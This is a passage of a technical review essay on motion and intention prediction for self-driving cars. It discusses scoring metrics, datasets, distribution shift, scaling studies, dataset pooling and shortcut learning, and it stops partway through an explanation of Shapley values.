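# Do learned models of other agents' intentions generalise to unfamiliar social situations?

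## What is predicted, and what makes a situation unfamiliar

Motion prediction, or trajectory forecasting, estimates where people and vehicles will move over the next few seconds from their recent movements. Self-driving cars and mobile robots depend on it because they have to choose a path before they can see where the people around them will go. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie et al., 2025) sorts the methods into three families: models that extrapolate from the laws of motion, models that treat each person as pursuing a reward, and neural networks that learn patterns of movement from recordings. The neural networks now dominate the benchmarks, but it is much less clear whether the patterns they learn about people in one set of streets hold for other people, in other places, and in situations the recordings barely cover.

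### A driver and a pedestrian at a kerb

A driver approaches a crossing where a pedestrian stands at the kerb. The pedestrian's *goal* is to be at a shop on the other side. The *intention* is what the pedestrian is trying to do now to get there, which is to cross. The *manoeuvre* is the recognisable movement that carries out the intention, in this case stepping off the kerb and walking over. The *trajectory* is the sequence of positions the pedestrian passes through, recorded ten times per second in most datasets. The same levels apply to the driver, who has a destination across town, an intention to yield or to go first, a manoeuvre such as braking to a stop, and a trajectory whose positions bunch together a few metres short of the crossing.

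One intention can produce many trajectories, since a driver can yield by stopping at the line or by rolling slowly towards it. One trajectory can also fit several intentions. For the first second or two, a car slowing for a pedestrian moves just like a car whose driver is looking for a parking space.

*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) distinguishes intention from action using the example of a person who wants to reach a store across the road. The person may use the traffic light or wait for a gap, but the wish to cross stays the same throughout. Nobody can observe that wish directly, whereas a camera can record whether the person walked in front of a particular car. The paper also shows that the terms "intention prediction" and "action prediction" occur about equally often in the literature, and that with few exceptions both mean predicting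 the action. Wang and colleagues found that researchers variously represent an intention as a goal point, a target area, a manoeuvre or a navigation signal. A paper that reports good intention prediction may therefore have tested something close to path prediction.

### The task and how a predictor learns it

Let $x$ stand for everything that a predictor (the learned model) receives: the positions of the tracked road users over the last few seconds, usually with speed and heading, and a map of lanes and crosswalks. Let $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ be the positions that one road user will go on to occupy. The predictor outputs a set of candidate futures, each with a probability:

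$$\{(\hat y^{(1)}, p_1), \dots, (\hat y^{(K)}, p_K)\}$$

*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes the usual task as predicting $K$ candidate trajectories and a probability for each, with $K = 6$. Several candidates are needed because the same past can lead to different futures. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left. When someone is waiting at the kerb, one candidate might have the car stop and another might have it drive through. The output doesn't label either candidate as yielding, so any information the predictor has picked up about the driver's intention is in the shapes of the candidates and their probabilities.

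Training needs no human labels. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Argoverse 2* that a recording can be cut in two, with the first part fed to the network and the second used as the right answer. In the most common scheme, which Knoche and colleagues describe and which is usually called winner-takes-all, the network produces its candidates and the training program finds the one closest to what the road user really did. The program then adjusts the network so that this candidate would have been closer still, and a further term in the training objective raises the probability on candidates that fit. The program leaves the other candidates' paths as they were, because pulling all six towards the single recorded future would tend to collapse them into an average. The average of stopping and driving through is a car that halts in the middle of the crossing. After hundreds of thousands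 of scenes, the network imitates recorded motion well.

Each recording shows only one future, so the training data don't show what the same driver would have done if the pedestrian had stepped back. The training objective also doesn't refer to people's reasons for moving, so any regularity that brings a candidate closer to the recorded path lowers the training error, even if it is unrelated to why the person moved.

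Context helps a great deal. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the motion of vehicles and measured its average error over eight seconds, counting only the best of six predictions. The error was 2.63 metres when the network had only the vehicle's own past motion, and 1.34 metres when it also had the map, the traffic lights and the other road users. A baseline that assumed each vehicle would keep its present velocity had an error of 11 metres, though it made only one prediction.

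Most predictors forecast each road user separately, which can go wrong when a driver meets a pedestrian at the kerb. Suppose the forecast for the driver is 50% yield and 50% go, and the forecast for the pedestrian is 50% cross and 50% wait. Each forecast may be right on its own, but multiplying them gives a 25% probability that both go and a 25% probability that both wait, although in nearly all real encounters one goes and the other waits. Ettinger and colleagues argue for joint prediction for this reason, citing the example of a vehicle that waits for a pedestrian to clear the crosswalk before it turns. They built a separate test in which the predictor must forecast two interacting road users together. Both are vehicles in 77.5% of its scenes, and a vehicle meets a pedestrian in 14.9%.

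### How a prediction is scored

The basic measures are distances in metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and actual position, averaged over the path, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of it:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat y_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat y_T - y_T \rVert$$

With six candidates, the benchmarks usually score only the closest, giving the best-of-six errors minADE and minFDE. The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which none of the six endpoints comes near the real one (within two metres for Argoverse 2). Waymo's benchmark sets a stricter limit for slow road users than for fast ones, and separate limits for drifting sideways and for getting the speed wrong.

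None of these measures uses the probabilities. Brier-minFDE does, and it is the main score on Argoverse 2. In the form given in *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026), it adds a penalty to the final error, where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the best-fitting candidate:

$$\text{Brier-minFDE} = \mathrm{minFDE} + (1 - p)^2$$

Suppose the car in the kerb example yields, and the predictor had listed "yields" with exactly the right path but given it a probability of 0.1, and "goes first" 0.9. The minFDE and minADE are both 0, and the case does not count as a miss. The forecast is perfect by every best-of-six measure, although a planning system that relied on it would have expected the car to drive straight through. The Brier-minFDE is $0 + (1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$. It would have been 0.01 if the two probabilities had been swapped.

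So Brier-minFDE does penalise a misread intention, but only lightly. The penalty can never exceed 1, which is equivalent to one metre of error at the endpoint. A rival predictor that correctly gave "yields" a probability of 0.9 but placed the stopping point 90 centimetres too far forward would score $0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91$, which is worse than 0.81.

Counting only the best of six candidates greatly reduces the reported error. BANet, which won the 2022 Argoverse 2 competition, had a final error of 4.61 metres when it could submit only its most probable candidate and 1.36 metres when the benchmark counted the best of six, according to the leaderboard that Wilson and colleagues reproduce. Its Brier-minFDE was 1.92, so the probability penalty averaged 0.56. A constant probability of about 0.25 on the closest candidate would produce that penalty, while equal weights on all six would produce a penalty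 of 0.69. BANet's probabilities were therefore only modestly better than equal weighting. However, several of the six candidates may depict the same manoeuvre with slightly different endpoints, in which case a low probability on the closest one is little evidence of whether the predictor had the manoeuvre right.

Allowing more predictions also inflates the distance scores. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as the number rose, even when the predictor had little confidence in the accurate one. They therefore proposed mean average precision (mAP), which penalises confident predictions that end up in the wrong place. With this measure, the gains stopped at three predictions for horizons of three and five seconds, and at six for eight seconds.

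Waymo's benchmark now ranks systems by a variant, soft mAP, which favours candidates that cover distinct possibilities. Knoche and colleagues show how much a predictor's apparent quality can depend on the choice of score. They trained one network on the Waymo data and selected its six candidates in two ways. The candidates selected for distance had a minFDE of 1.03 metres and a soft mAP of 0.16, while those selected for coverage had a minFDE of 1.33 metres and a soft mAP of 0.50.

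The same experiments bear on *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Knoche and colleagues took a network trained with winner-takes-all and chose new endpoints that would minimise the expected error if the network's probabilities were right. The error rose from 1.05 to 1.08 metres when it should have fallen, which they attribute to probabilities that did not reflect the real uncertainty. The increase is small, but it occurred in test scenes that contained nothing unfamiliar.

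A more direct way to test intention is to define a few classes, such as crossing and not crossing, and count how often the predictor picks the right one. Wang and colleagues note that this measure, classification accuracy, is the common one where researchers treat intention as a manoeuvre or a task. It requires someone to judge and label what each person intended, and only some datasets have such labels.

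### The recordings

Much of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. The *Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Ettinger et al.) has more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six US cities, and models receive about one second of motion and predict the next eight. *Argoverse 2* has 250,000 scenes from Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C., and models receive five seconds and predict the next six. *ETH/UCY* combines two older collections, with about 40 minutes of fixed-camera footage of pedestrians in Zurich and Nicosia. *rounD* has about six hours of drone footage of cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians at three German roundabouts.

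Two further datasets show pedestrians from a driver's viewpoint. *JAAD* (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds, cut from roughly 240 hours of driving (*Agreeing to Cross*, 2017). The original dataset paper, *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016), describes labels for the weather, the pedestrian's age group, whether the crossing is designated, and when somebody starts and stops looking or crossing. *PIE* (Pedestrian Intention Estimation), a successor from the same group, has about six hours of video, almost ten times as many frames as JAAD, and human judgements of whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. However, *TrajFusionNet* (2025), which tests a crossing predictor on both datasets, notes that all of PIE comes from Toronto in clear weather.

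The large driving datasets contain a higher share of difficult scenes than ordinary driving does. Wilson and colleagues write that "much of driving is boring", and they searched their logs for crowded scenes, unusual movements and rare kinds of road user. Ettinger and colleagues likewise looked for merges, unprotected turns and encounters between vehicles and pedestrians. But the benchmarks are easy in another respect. Wilson and colleagues divided their scenes at random, 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing, so the test scenes come from the same six cities and the same kinds of driver as the training scenes. A good score on such a test means that the predictor can handle new recordings from the places and kinds of driver it was trained on.

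### Ways a situation can be new

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which a model learned and those in which it has to work. The standard analysis splits the joint probability of inputs and outcomes into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ describes which scenes turn up, and $P(y \mid x)$ describes what people do in them. Either can change without the other.

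Suppose a car leaves a town of right-angled junctions for one full of roundabouts, where drivers give way as the rules would suggest. Wang and colleagues use the statistical term *covariate shift* for this kind of change, in which the inputs are new but the way behaviour depends on them stays the same. A predictor may still fail, because training tested its outputs only on scenes like those in the recordings and did not constrain them on very different scenes.

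Researchers can create such a shift without collecting new data. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turned the map of each Waymo scene into a graph, grouped the graphs by structure and kept the most distinctive groups out of training. They did the same with the 15% of scenes that scored highest for safety relevance to the car. The sensors and file format stay the same, so a fall in accuracy cannot come from a change of equipment. The drawback is that all the drivers are still Americans in the same six cities.

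The opposite case is a *concept shift*, in which the input looks the same but people act differently. For example, the same car might approach the same kind of crossing in two towns, at the same speed and the same distance from the kerb, but drivers in one town stop while drivers in the other expect the pedestrian to wait. More data from the first town will only make the predictor more confident in the wrong answer for the second. Formal rules don't reliably predict behaviour either, since drivers speed, cross solid lines and ignore stop signs, as Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out. How often drivers break these rules can also differ from place to place.

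Moving a model from one place to another tends to change both its inputs and how people behave. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit, and that behaviour differs too, so what a model has learned about pedestrians "might not generalize". Wang and colleagues add *label shift*, a change in the overall mix of outcomes, such as more people crossing and fewer waiting, and stress that all these changes can occur together.

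Whether a difference counts as a concept shift or a new input also depends on what the input records. A predictor that receives only positions and a lane map cannot tell the two towns apart, so for it the difference in manners is a concept shift. If the input included the town's name, the same difference would appear as a new input, and the predictor could learn the local custom from examples in the second town. The usual inputs omit much of what matters socially. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 trajectory datasets and observes that surface statistics such as speed, density and road layout do not in themselves capture interaction patterns, social norms or what people are trying to do.

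A situation can also be unfamiliar because it is a *new combination of familiar elements*. Say a city has 20 kinds of junction and 20 patterns of surrounding traffic. A dataset can contain each of these 40 elements many times and still lack most of the 400 pairings. This is strictly a covariate shift, but it deserves separate treatment because a predictor that had learned the parts properly should be able to combine them. Navarro and colleagues cite a benchmark, LongComp, that tests this. It describes each scene by the car's own context and its social context, and reserves certain pairings for the test.

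A *new partner* poses a different difficulty, especially for machines that deal with the same person repeatedly, such as a household robot or a teammate in a game. If half of all pedestrians always wait for an approaching car and the other half always go, a predictor that gives every pedestrian a 50% chance of waiting is perfectly calibrated over the population but can't distinguish those who will wait from those who will go. A system can learn a particular person's habits only by watching that person for a while or by trying something and seeing the response.

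Finally, people may *change because the system is there*. Write $a$ for what the machine does in the next few seconds and $\pi(a \mid x)$ for how likely it is to do it. The behaviour in the recordings is then an average over the actions of whichever vehicle was on the road at the time:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\,\pi(a \mid x)$$

Replacing the car with a more cautious one in the same street changes $\pi$, and therefore the left-hand side, even if every pedestrian is exactly as bold or as timid as before. Over months $P(y \mid x, a)$ may change too, for instance if pedestrians learn that a driverless car always stops and begin to step out in front of it. Recordings from before the car's arrival cannot contain that behaviour. *Open-loop* tests, which compare predictions with a fixed recording, cannot reveal it either, because the recorded people do the same thing whatever the system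 decides. Only *closed-loop* tests, in which the system acts and the others respond, might reveal it, and Wang and colleagues note that the existing benchmarks are usually open-loop.

Researchers disagree about which of these changes harms predictions most, and so about the remedy. Some think the recordings are too narrow, and that training on a wide enough range of places and people will restore the lost accuracy. Others blame shortcuts, which are regularities that predict well on the training data but fail elsewhere, and they expect that more data of the same sort will not fix the problem. A third group wants to build in assumptions that remain true outside the training data, such as that people pursue goals and that vehicles can only turn so sharply. A fourth argues that prediction cannot be separated from interaction, because what a person does depends partly on what the machine does,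 so developers have to train and test their models among people who respond.

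## The case that broader training data is enough

The argument for broader data starts from behaviour that road users share everywhere. Drivers in Stuttgart and in San Francisco keep to their lanes, slow down for bends and try not to hit anyone, and pedestrians in both cities wait for gaps in the traffic. A predictor can learn these regularities from recordings of any city, but the public datasets cover only a small part of the world's roads. Argoverse 2 covers 2,220 kilometres, and Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Features* that it includes only a few roundabouts. At a roundabout in their own test recordings, a predictor trained on Argoverse 2 struggled to keep its forecasts on the road. On the broad-data view, the predictor struggled because it had seen too few roundabouts, not because the people were unfamiliar, and more recordings of roundabouts would fix the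 problem.

Broader training data might also help with concept shifts, such as the one between the two towns where drivers treat waiting pedestrians differently. Towns where drivers carry on probably differ in other ways too, such as pedestrians standing further back from the kerb and cars holding their speed as they approach. These clues are already in the input, so a predictor trained on data from two hundred towns might learn to use them to tell the two kinds of town apart.

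Westny and colleagues note that large models in other fields have learned highly transferable representations from diverse data, and that pooling every trajectory dataset could in theory achieve the same for trajectory prediction. If this view is right, error should fall steadily as the training data grow, and a predictor's error in a new place should depend mainly on how well its training scenes cover that place.

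### Waymo's scaling study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (June 2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo tested the effect of scale with far more data than any public dataset holds. Their 59.8 million segments of 30 seconds each amount to about 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, compared with 763 hours in the public dataset Argoverse 2. Human safety drivers were at the wheel throughout, in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

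Their model works much like a language model. It divides movement into small standard displacements, called motion tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token for up to eight road users at once. It then draws a token for each one and repeats this until it has covered the next 11 seconds. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next movement. Unlike the best-of-six errors, this loss rises steeply when the model gives the true outcome a low probability.

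The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), at seven levels of computing effort spanning more than a hundredfold range. At each level they varied the size of the model against the number of training examples to find the best combination. The loss of the best model then followed a power law in the computation $C$, plus a constant:

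$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty, \qquad b < 0$$

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above the floor $L_\infty$. To use the added computation well, developers have to enlarge both the model and the dataset. The best number of parameters grew as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of examples as $C^{0.44}$, so ten times the computation calls for about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples. For the same amount of computation, the best motion model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and so needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect the reason is that most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many recordings to learn the less common manoeuvres. This explanation fits the view that existing recordings cover too little.

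The floor is harder to interpret, and the study does not establish its cause. It may reflect real unpredictability in what people do, in which case more data would not lower it. It could also be an artefact, since the team reused data over several passes, drew overlapping examples from the same segments, and gave the model only basic information about each scene.

Closed-loop driving improved as well. The researchers briefly trained each model further to drive the car along a set route, then ran it in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Some surrounding road users replayed recordings, and others responded to the car using a model that imitates recorded behaviour. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or travelled much further or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell along a similar curve to the loss. Several earlier studies found that better open-loop scores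 didn't carry over to closed-loop driving, but they compared models of different designs, whereas this one changed only the scale. The team cautions that it tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law for failures or distance errors.

All of these results come from held-out scenes in Waymo's own recordings, and the team leaves the effect of the geographic mix to later work. The main weakness of scaling curves as evidence for the broad-data view is that they measure how fast a predictor improves in the places it has trained on, which may be quite different from how fast it improves elsewhere. A model could reach the lowest achievable error in San Francisco and still fail in Singapore, where people drive on the left, because San Francisco recordings contain no left-hand traffic, however many are collected. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that a second motion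 model of this type also improves with more data "within a certain range", but it too relies on validation loss.

One of Waymo's experiments goes a little further. The team removed its own cars' trajectories from the training data, then tested how well the models predicted those cars. The models did reasonably well and kept improving with scale. Ten miles of data on other road users were as useful as two to three miles of data that included Waymo's own car. So what a model learns from some drivers carries over to others, at least on the same streets and with the same sensors.

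### Pooling the public datasets

An older study shows what happens when the source of the recordings changes. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted the Waymo and Argoverse 2 datasets and nuScenes, a smaller dataset from the United States and Singapore, into a common format. They trained three predictors on each dataset alone and on all three together. The results for MTR, the largest of the predictors, are typical (Brier-minFDE, lower is better):

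| Training data | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

A predictor trained on one dataset did much worse on the others. More data didn't make up for this. MTR did worse on nuScenes when trained on 1.8 million Waymo trajectories than when trained on 32,000 trajectories from nuScenes itself. Variety seems to have helped more. Feng and colleagues cut every training set to 30,000 trajectories and repeated the test with a smaller predictor, AutoBot. Training on data from Waymo, whose dataset has about twice the share of turns that the other two have, still produced the lowest average error across the three datasets (3.89, against 4.21 for Argoverse 2 and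 4.91 for nuScenes).

Pooling helped most where the original data were scarcest. MTR's error on nuScenes fell from 2.86 to 2.27, which put it first on that dataset's public leaderboard at the time. Most of the gain came from manoeuvres that are rare in nuScenes. The error on right U-turns fell from 8.13 to 2.98, while the error on straight driving fell only from 2.58 to 2.31. Pooling made no difference on Waymo's scenes, where the other two datasets added little.

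This pattern fits the broad-data view well, but the pool included training scenes from every dataset in the test. The result therefore shows that adding a place to the training data helps in that place, and that data from elsewhere can help further, but not that a predictor trained on enough places will work in one that is missing. The difficulty remains with a newer design. *RetroMotion* (2025) trained a predictor on Waymo data and tested it on Argoverse 2, where its prediction error (Brier-minFDE) was 3.51. The three predictors in UniTraj had scored between 3.23 and 3.63 on the same transfer, and MTR had reached 2.08 with Argoverse 2's own training data. RetroMotion had a lower miss rate than any of them, at 31% against 40% or more.

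Some of the drop in performance between datasets may come from technical differences rather than from how people behave. Gao, Luan and colleagues (2025) isolated one such difference in *OmniTraj*, using recordings of professional basketball players. They trained a predictor on tracks sampled at 5 and 2.5 frames per second and tested it at 1 frame per second, so the game and the kind of player stayed the same. Adding the frame rate to the input cut the average error of the best of 20 predictions by 37%. Without that input, a predictor can process a change in camera settings as if people were moving differently. The driving datasets in UniTraj share a frame rate, so this problem cannot explain their results, but they differ in their sensors, labelling and maps.

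The same paper comes closer than UniTraj to a fair test of pooling. Gao and colleagues trained a model on ten datasets of human motion and tested it on two held-out datasets. Its average displacement errors were 1.01 and 0.93, compared with 3.40 and 3.58 for an earlier pre-trained model that assumed a fixed frame rate. Better handling of time accounts for some of this large improvement, and the comparison doesn't separate it from the effect of wider training.

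Demmler and colleagues kept the recording equipment similar by using their own test vehicles in both Stuttgart and Sunnyvale, California. The predictor they trained in Stuttgart had a prediction error (Brier-minFDE) of 1.30 in Sunnyvale, slightly better than the 1.35 of the predictor trained there. The Sunnyvale predictor did much worse in Stuttgart, with an error of 2.42 against 1.34 for the local predictor. The Stuttgart recordings were more numerous and more evenly split between town and country, while the Sunnyvale recordings contained more motorway driving. Training on both sets gave the lowest error in both places, 1.17 in Sunnyvale and 1.32 in Stuttgart.

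This is probably the most encouraging result for the broad-data view, because changing country barely hurt performance once the training set was varied enough. But it compares only two places, and people drive on the right in both. Feng and colleagues ran a harder test on nuPlan, another driving dataset, with 10,000 samples from each city. AutoBot's error in Pittsburgh was 2.4 when it was trained there, 4.1 when trained in Boston and 4.9 when trained in Singapore.

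### How well one dataset covers another

If transfer depends mainly on coverage, measuring coverage in advance should let us predict which transfers will fail. Westny and colleagues tried this with their 24 datasets, which range from pedestrians outside a hotel to traffic on German motorways.

The researchers first trained a network to compress each road user's recent movements, and the map if available, into 32 numbers. The network had to use these numbers to reconstruct the observed movement and predict what came next. The researchers then averaged the numbers across the road users in each scene to give the scene a position in 32-dimensional space. Finally, they summarised each dataset as a Gaussian distribution (a bell-shaped cloud in 32 dimensions), whose spread combines the differences between scenes with the differences between road users within a scene.

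To compare two datasets they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $p$ for the distribution of the test dataset and $q$ for that of the training dataset, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(z)\,\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz$$

The divergence is large when the test data often fall where the training data almost never do. It stays fairly small when a broad training set covers a narrow test set, even if much of the training set is irrelevant to the test. Unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on which dataset is used for training, and so does transfer. The divergence was 358 with Waymo as the training set and nuScenes as the test set, and 36,602 with the roles swapped. The UniTraj results have the same asymmetry. MTR did fairly well on nuScenes after training on Waymo, but very badly on Waymo after training on nuScenes.

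Westny and colleagues then trained a separate predictor on each dataset and tested it without further training on the other 23, giving 552 pairs. The rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.811, where 1 would mean that the two ranked all the pairs identically. Three symmetric measures of distance reached only 0.41 to 0.48. So a fairly crude estimate of coverage, made without testing the predictor, is a good guide to which transfers will work.

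It is less clear how much we can learn from this about differences in social behaviour. The datasets differ enormously, and comparing average speeds alone gave a correlation of 0.624, so much of the ordering may come from obvious contrasts, such as that between pedestrians and motorway traffic. The error measure, a best-of-six distance over three seconds, also ignores the predictor's probabilities. The divergence compares only inputs, so it would be zero for a pure concept shift.

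### Events that stay rare

Covering rare events also takes a very large amount of data. If a pedestrian who has almost finished crossing turns back for a dropped bag in one recorded scene in a million, the 250,000 scenes of Argoverse 2 would contain 0.25 cases on average, with a 78% chance of containing none. Waymo's 59.8 million segments would contain about 60. To collect 600, Waymo would need ten times as much driving, or about 4.5 million hours.

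The event also remains one scene in a million however large the dataset becomes, so it always has a millionth of the weight in an average over scenes. If the error in these scenes fell from 10 metres to zero, the average error would fall by a hundredth of a millimetre, which is too little to see on a scaling curve. One such event might not matter much, but there are a great many kinds, and ten thousand of them, each equally rare, would together make up 1% of all scenes.

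A defender of broad data can fairly answer that learning depends on the number of cases as well as their share of the data, and that broader data does increase the number. Sixty examples may be enough if they resemble one another, or if the predictor can also learn from related events, such as other pedestrians changing direction. But the evidence from UniTraj is discouraging. Feng and colleagues graded the difficulty of scenes by how far the real endpoint lay from a simple extrapolation of past movement. Pooling datasets gave MTR about 63 times as many trajectories as nuScenes alone, and cut its error on nuScenes scenes of medium difficulty from 4.52 to 2.97, but on the hardest scenes only from 4.25 to 4.20.

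The usual reply is *targeted collection*, which means including rare scenes in the training data more often than they occur on the road. If developers search their logs for the pedestrian who turns back and raise the share of such scenes to one in 10,000, the event has a hundred times the weight in training with no increase in the total amount of data. Waymo's team already filtered its segments for interest and diversity. Baniodeh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Zheng and colleagues used 30,000 hours of driving from 23 kinds of scenario and found significant gains from increasing the share of rare ones.

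The more recent evidence is mostly about choosing places and datasets, which is easier than finding rare events. Demmler and colleagues conclude from their pooled results that a fairly small dataset from a second country is enough to help. Adding speed limits, stop lines and more detail about each vehicle to the input made no measurable difference, so they advise developers to focus on diversity. Westny and colleagues tested whether their divergence measure could guide the choice of a training set. Choosing by divergence gave one of the three best sources for 83.3% of the target datasets. Choosing the largest dataset did so for only 20.8%, and on average led to more than three times the error of the best available choice.

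Targeting only adds events that someone has thought of or that a search rule happens to catch, so other rare events remain as rare in the training data as before. It can also distort the predictor's probabilities. If developers make sudden reversals a hundred times more common in training than on the road, the predictor will tend to expect too many of them unless the developers correct for it.

*Simulated scenes* would remove the need to wait for rare events, but there is less evidence that they work. Feng and colleagues generated 30,000 artificial traffic scenes from rules and used them to train AutoBot before training it on nuScenes. Its Brier-minFDE error was 3.56, compared with 3.55 without the artificial scenes. A predictor trained only on the artificial scenes had an error of 14.35. Feng and colleagues blame the simplicity of the scenes and think more realistic ones might help. In 2025,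 Gao and colleagues included pedestrians from a virtual world among their ten training datasets, but their good results come from the whole mixture and don't show how much the virtual data contributed.

Simulation is more promising for unfamiliar roads than for unfamiliar behaviour. A simulator can easily produce a new junction or an unusual arrangement of cars, but something has to determine what the people in it do. If a programmer writes the rules, the predictor learns the programmer's idea of how people behave. If the rules come from a model that imitates recordings, as with some of the road users in Waymo's simulator, that model first has to generalise to the new situation itself.

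Westny and colleagues warn that more data can also harm a model if the data is low-quality or irrelevant, and they recommend choosing relevant datasets over pooling everything. They didn't test this, and three of the four works they cite for it concern text for language models. UniTraj offers at most weak evidence of it. AutoBot, which has only 1.5 million parameters, did slightly worse on Argoverse 2 after training on the pooled datasets (2.54) than after training on Argoverse 2 alone (2.51), while the two larger predictors improved. Feng and colleagues attribute this to AutoBot's limited capacity. A larger model is not always an option, since a car has to compute its predictions on board within a fraction of a second.

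The harm is clearer when developers add datasets one after another. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on Waymo data and then continued on Argoverse 2. Its error on Argoverse 2 fell by 0.92, but its error on Waymo rose by 0.52. Westny and colleagues found that this kind of forgetting tended to be worse the more the two datasets differed, although they compared only 20 pairs. Developers who extend a predictor one city at a time therefore have to keep testing it in the earlier cities or retrain it on all of them together.

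## The case that predictors learn shortcuts

A pedestrian will usually still be walking the same way, at about the same speed, four seconds later, and most cars carry on down their lane. A predictor that learns only this will be right most of the time, and it can score well without learning who gives way to whom. It would do badly in a crowded square, where people constantly adjust to one another. On this view, training on more places is not enough, because the regularities that are easiest to learn may have little to do with why people move.

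An invented example shows how an average can favour the wrong predictor. The first predictor ignores neighbours. It is exactly right when people move independently, and it errs by 4 metres when they interact. The second takes neighbours into account and errs by 0.3 metres everywhere. If people interact in a share $q$ of the scenes, the average errors are

$$E_{\text{ignores}} = 4q, \qquad E_{\text{models}} = 0.3$$

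When agents interact in 5% of scenes, the first predictor has an average error of 0.2 metres and looks better than the second. Above 7.5%, the second has the lower average error, and at 50% the first predictor's error is 2.0 metres, nearly seven times the second's. The first predictor would still look better with ten times as many scenes if agents interacted in only 5% of them.

The example leaves out a better predictor, one that ignores neighbours when they don't matter and models them when they do. At 5% its average error would be only 0.015 metres, so training should favour it. Anyone making the shortcut argument must therefore explain why training doesn't produce this predictor. The most likely reason is that the data contain little evidence about interactions. A person's own motion is informative in every scene, whereas interactions are rare and may involve one neighbour among dozens,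 so a network can easily learn coincidences instead.

*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius et al., 2024) gives an example of such a coincidence. Two cars approach a junction on closely matching paths, and a predictor that has learned to rely on the match predicts that the second car will keep following the first. If the second car turns left instead, an autonomous vehicle relying on the prediction could collide with it. Researchers suspect similar shortcuts in language models that pass standard tests of what a character believes but fail slightly altered versions.

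### Predicting that everyone walks straight on

In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) compared neural networks with a rule that needs no training. The rule repeats the last step a pedestrian took, so it always forecasts a straight line at constant speed. They trained each network on four of the five ETH/UCY locations and tested it on the fifth. When each method was limited to one forecast for the next 4.8 seconds, the rule had an average displacement error of 0.39 metres, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 metres for the two best networks.

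Part of the explanation was a shortcut. At one location, outside a hotel, most people walk up and down the image, while at the other four they mostly walk across it. A simple network trained on those four had an error of 1.59 metres at the hotel. The error fell to 0.30 metres when the team gave the network each person's steps instead of their positions in the scene and rotated the training paths at random. The network had learned which way the walkways ran relative to the camera, which helped at the training locations but increased its error at the hotel.

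Information about neighbours didn't help either. Adding the past movements of the 12 nearest people raised the network's average error from 0.42 to 0.47 metres. Even with the neighbours' true future positions, which no real system could have, the error was 0.44 metres. Schöller and colleagues say that interactions may be too complex for the networks to learn, or may have little effect on the average path in these recordings. The networks also received the neighbours' positions as a simple list, which did little to indicate which neighbours mattered.

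Networks have improved since then, and a straight line is no longer the best available forecast. *TrajEvo* (2025) used a language model to evolve simple prediction rules and tested them on the same recordings. The rules beat Social-LSTM, an early socially aware network, and at some locations the later Trajectron++, but not the newest specialised networks. These newer networks may have improved by modelling each person's own movement better, so their gains don't show that they have learned about interaction.

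To find out what a trained predictor relies on, researchers can remove parts of its input and measure the change in error. Removing one neighbour at a time can mislead. If two pedestrians block a car's path, removing either one changes nothing, because the other is still in the way. *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging an input's effect over all possible groups of the other inputs:

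$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the predictor's error when it receives only the inputs in $S$. A negative Shapley value means the input reduces the error on average. Suppose the error is 2 metres with neither pedestrian in the input and 1 metre with either or both. The first pedestrian added lowers the error by 1 metre and the second by nothing, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each a Shapley value of −0.5 metres.

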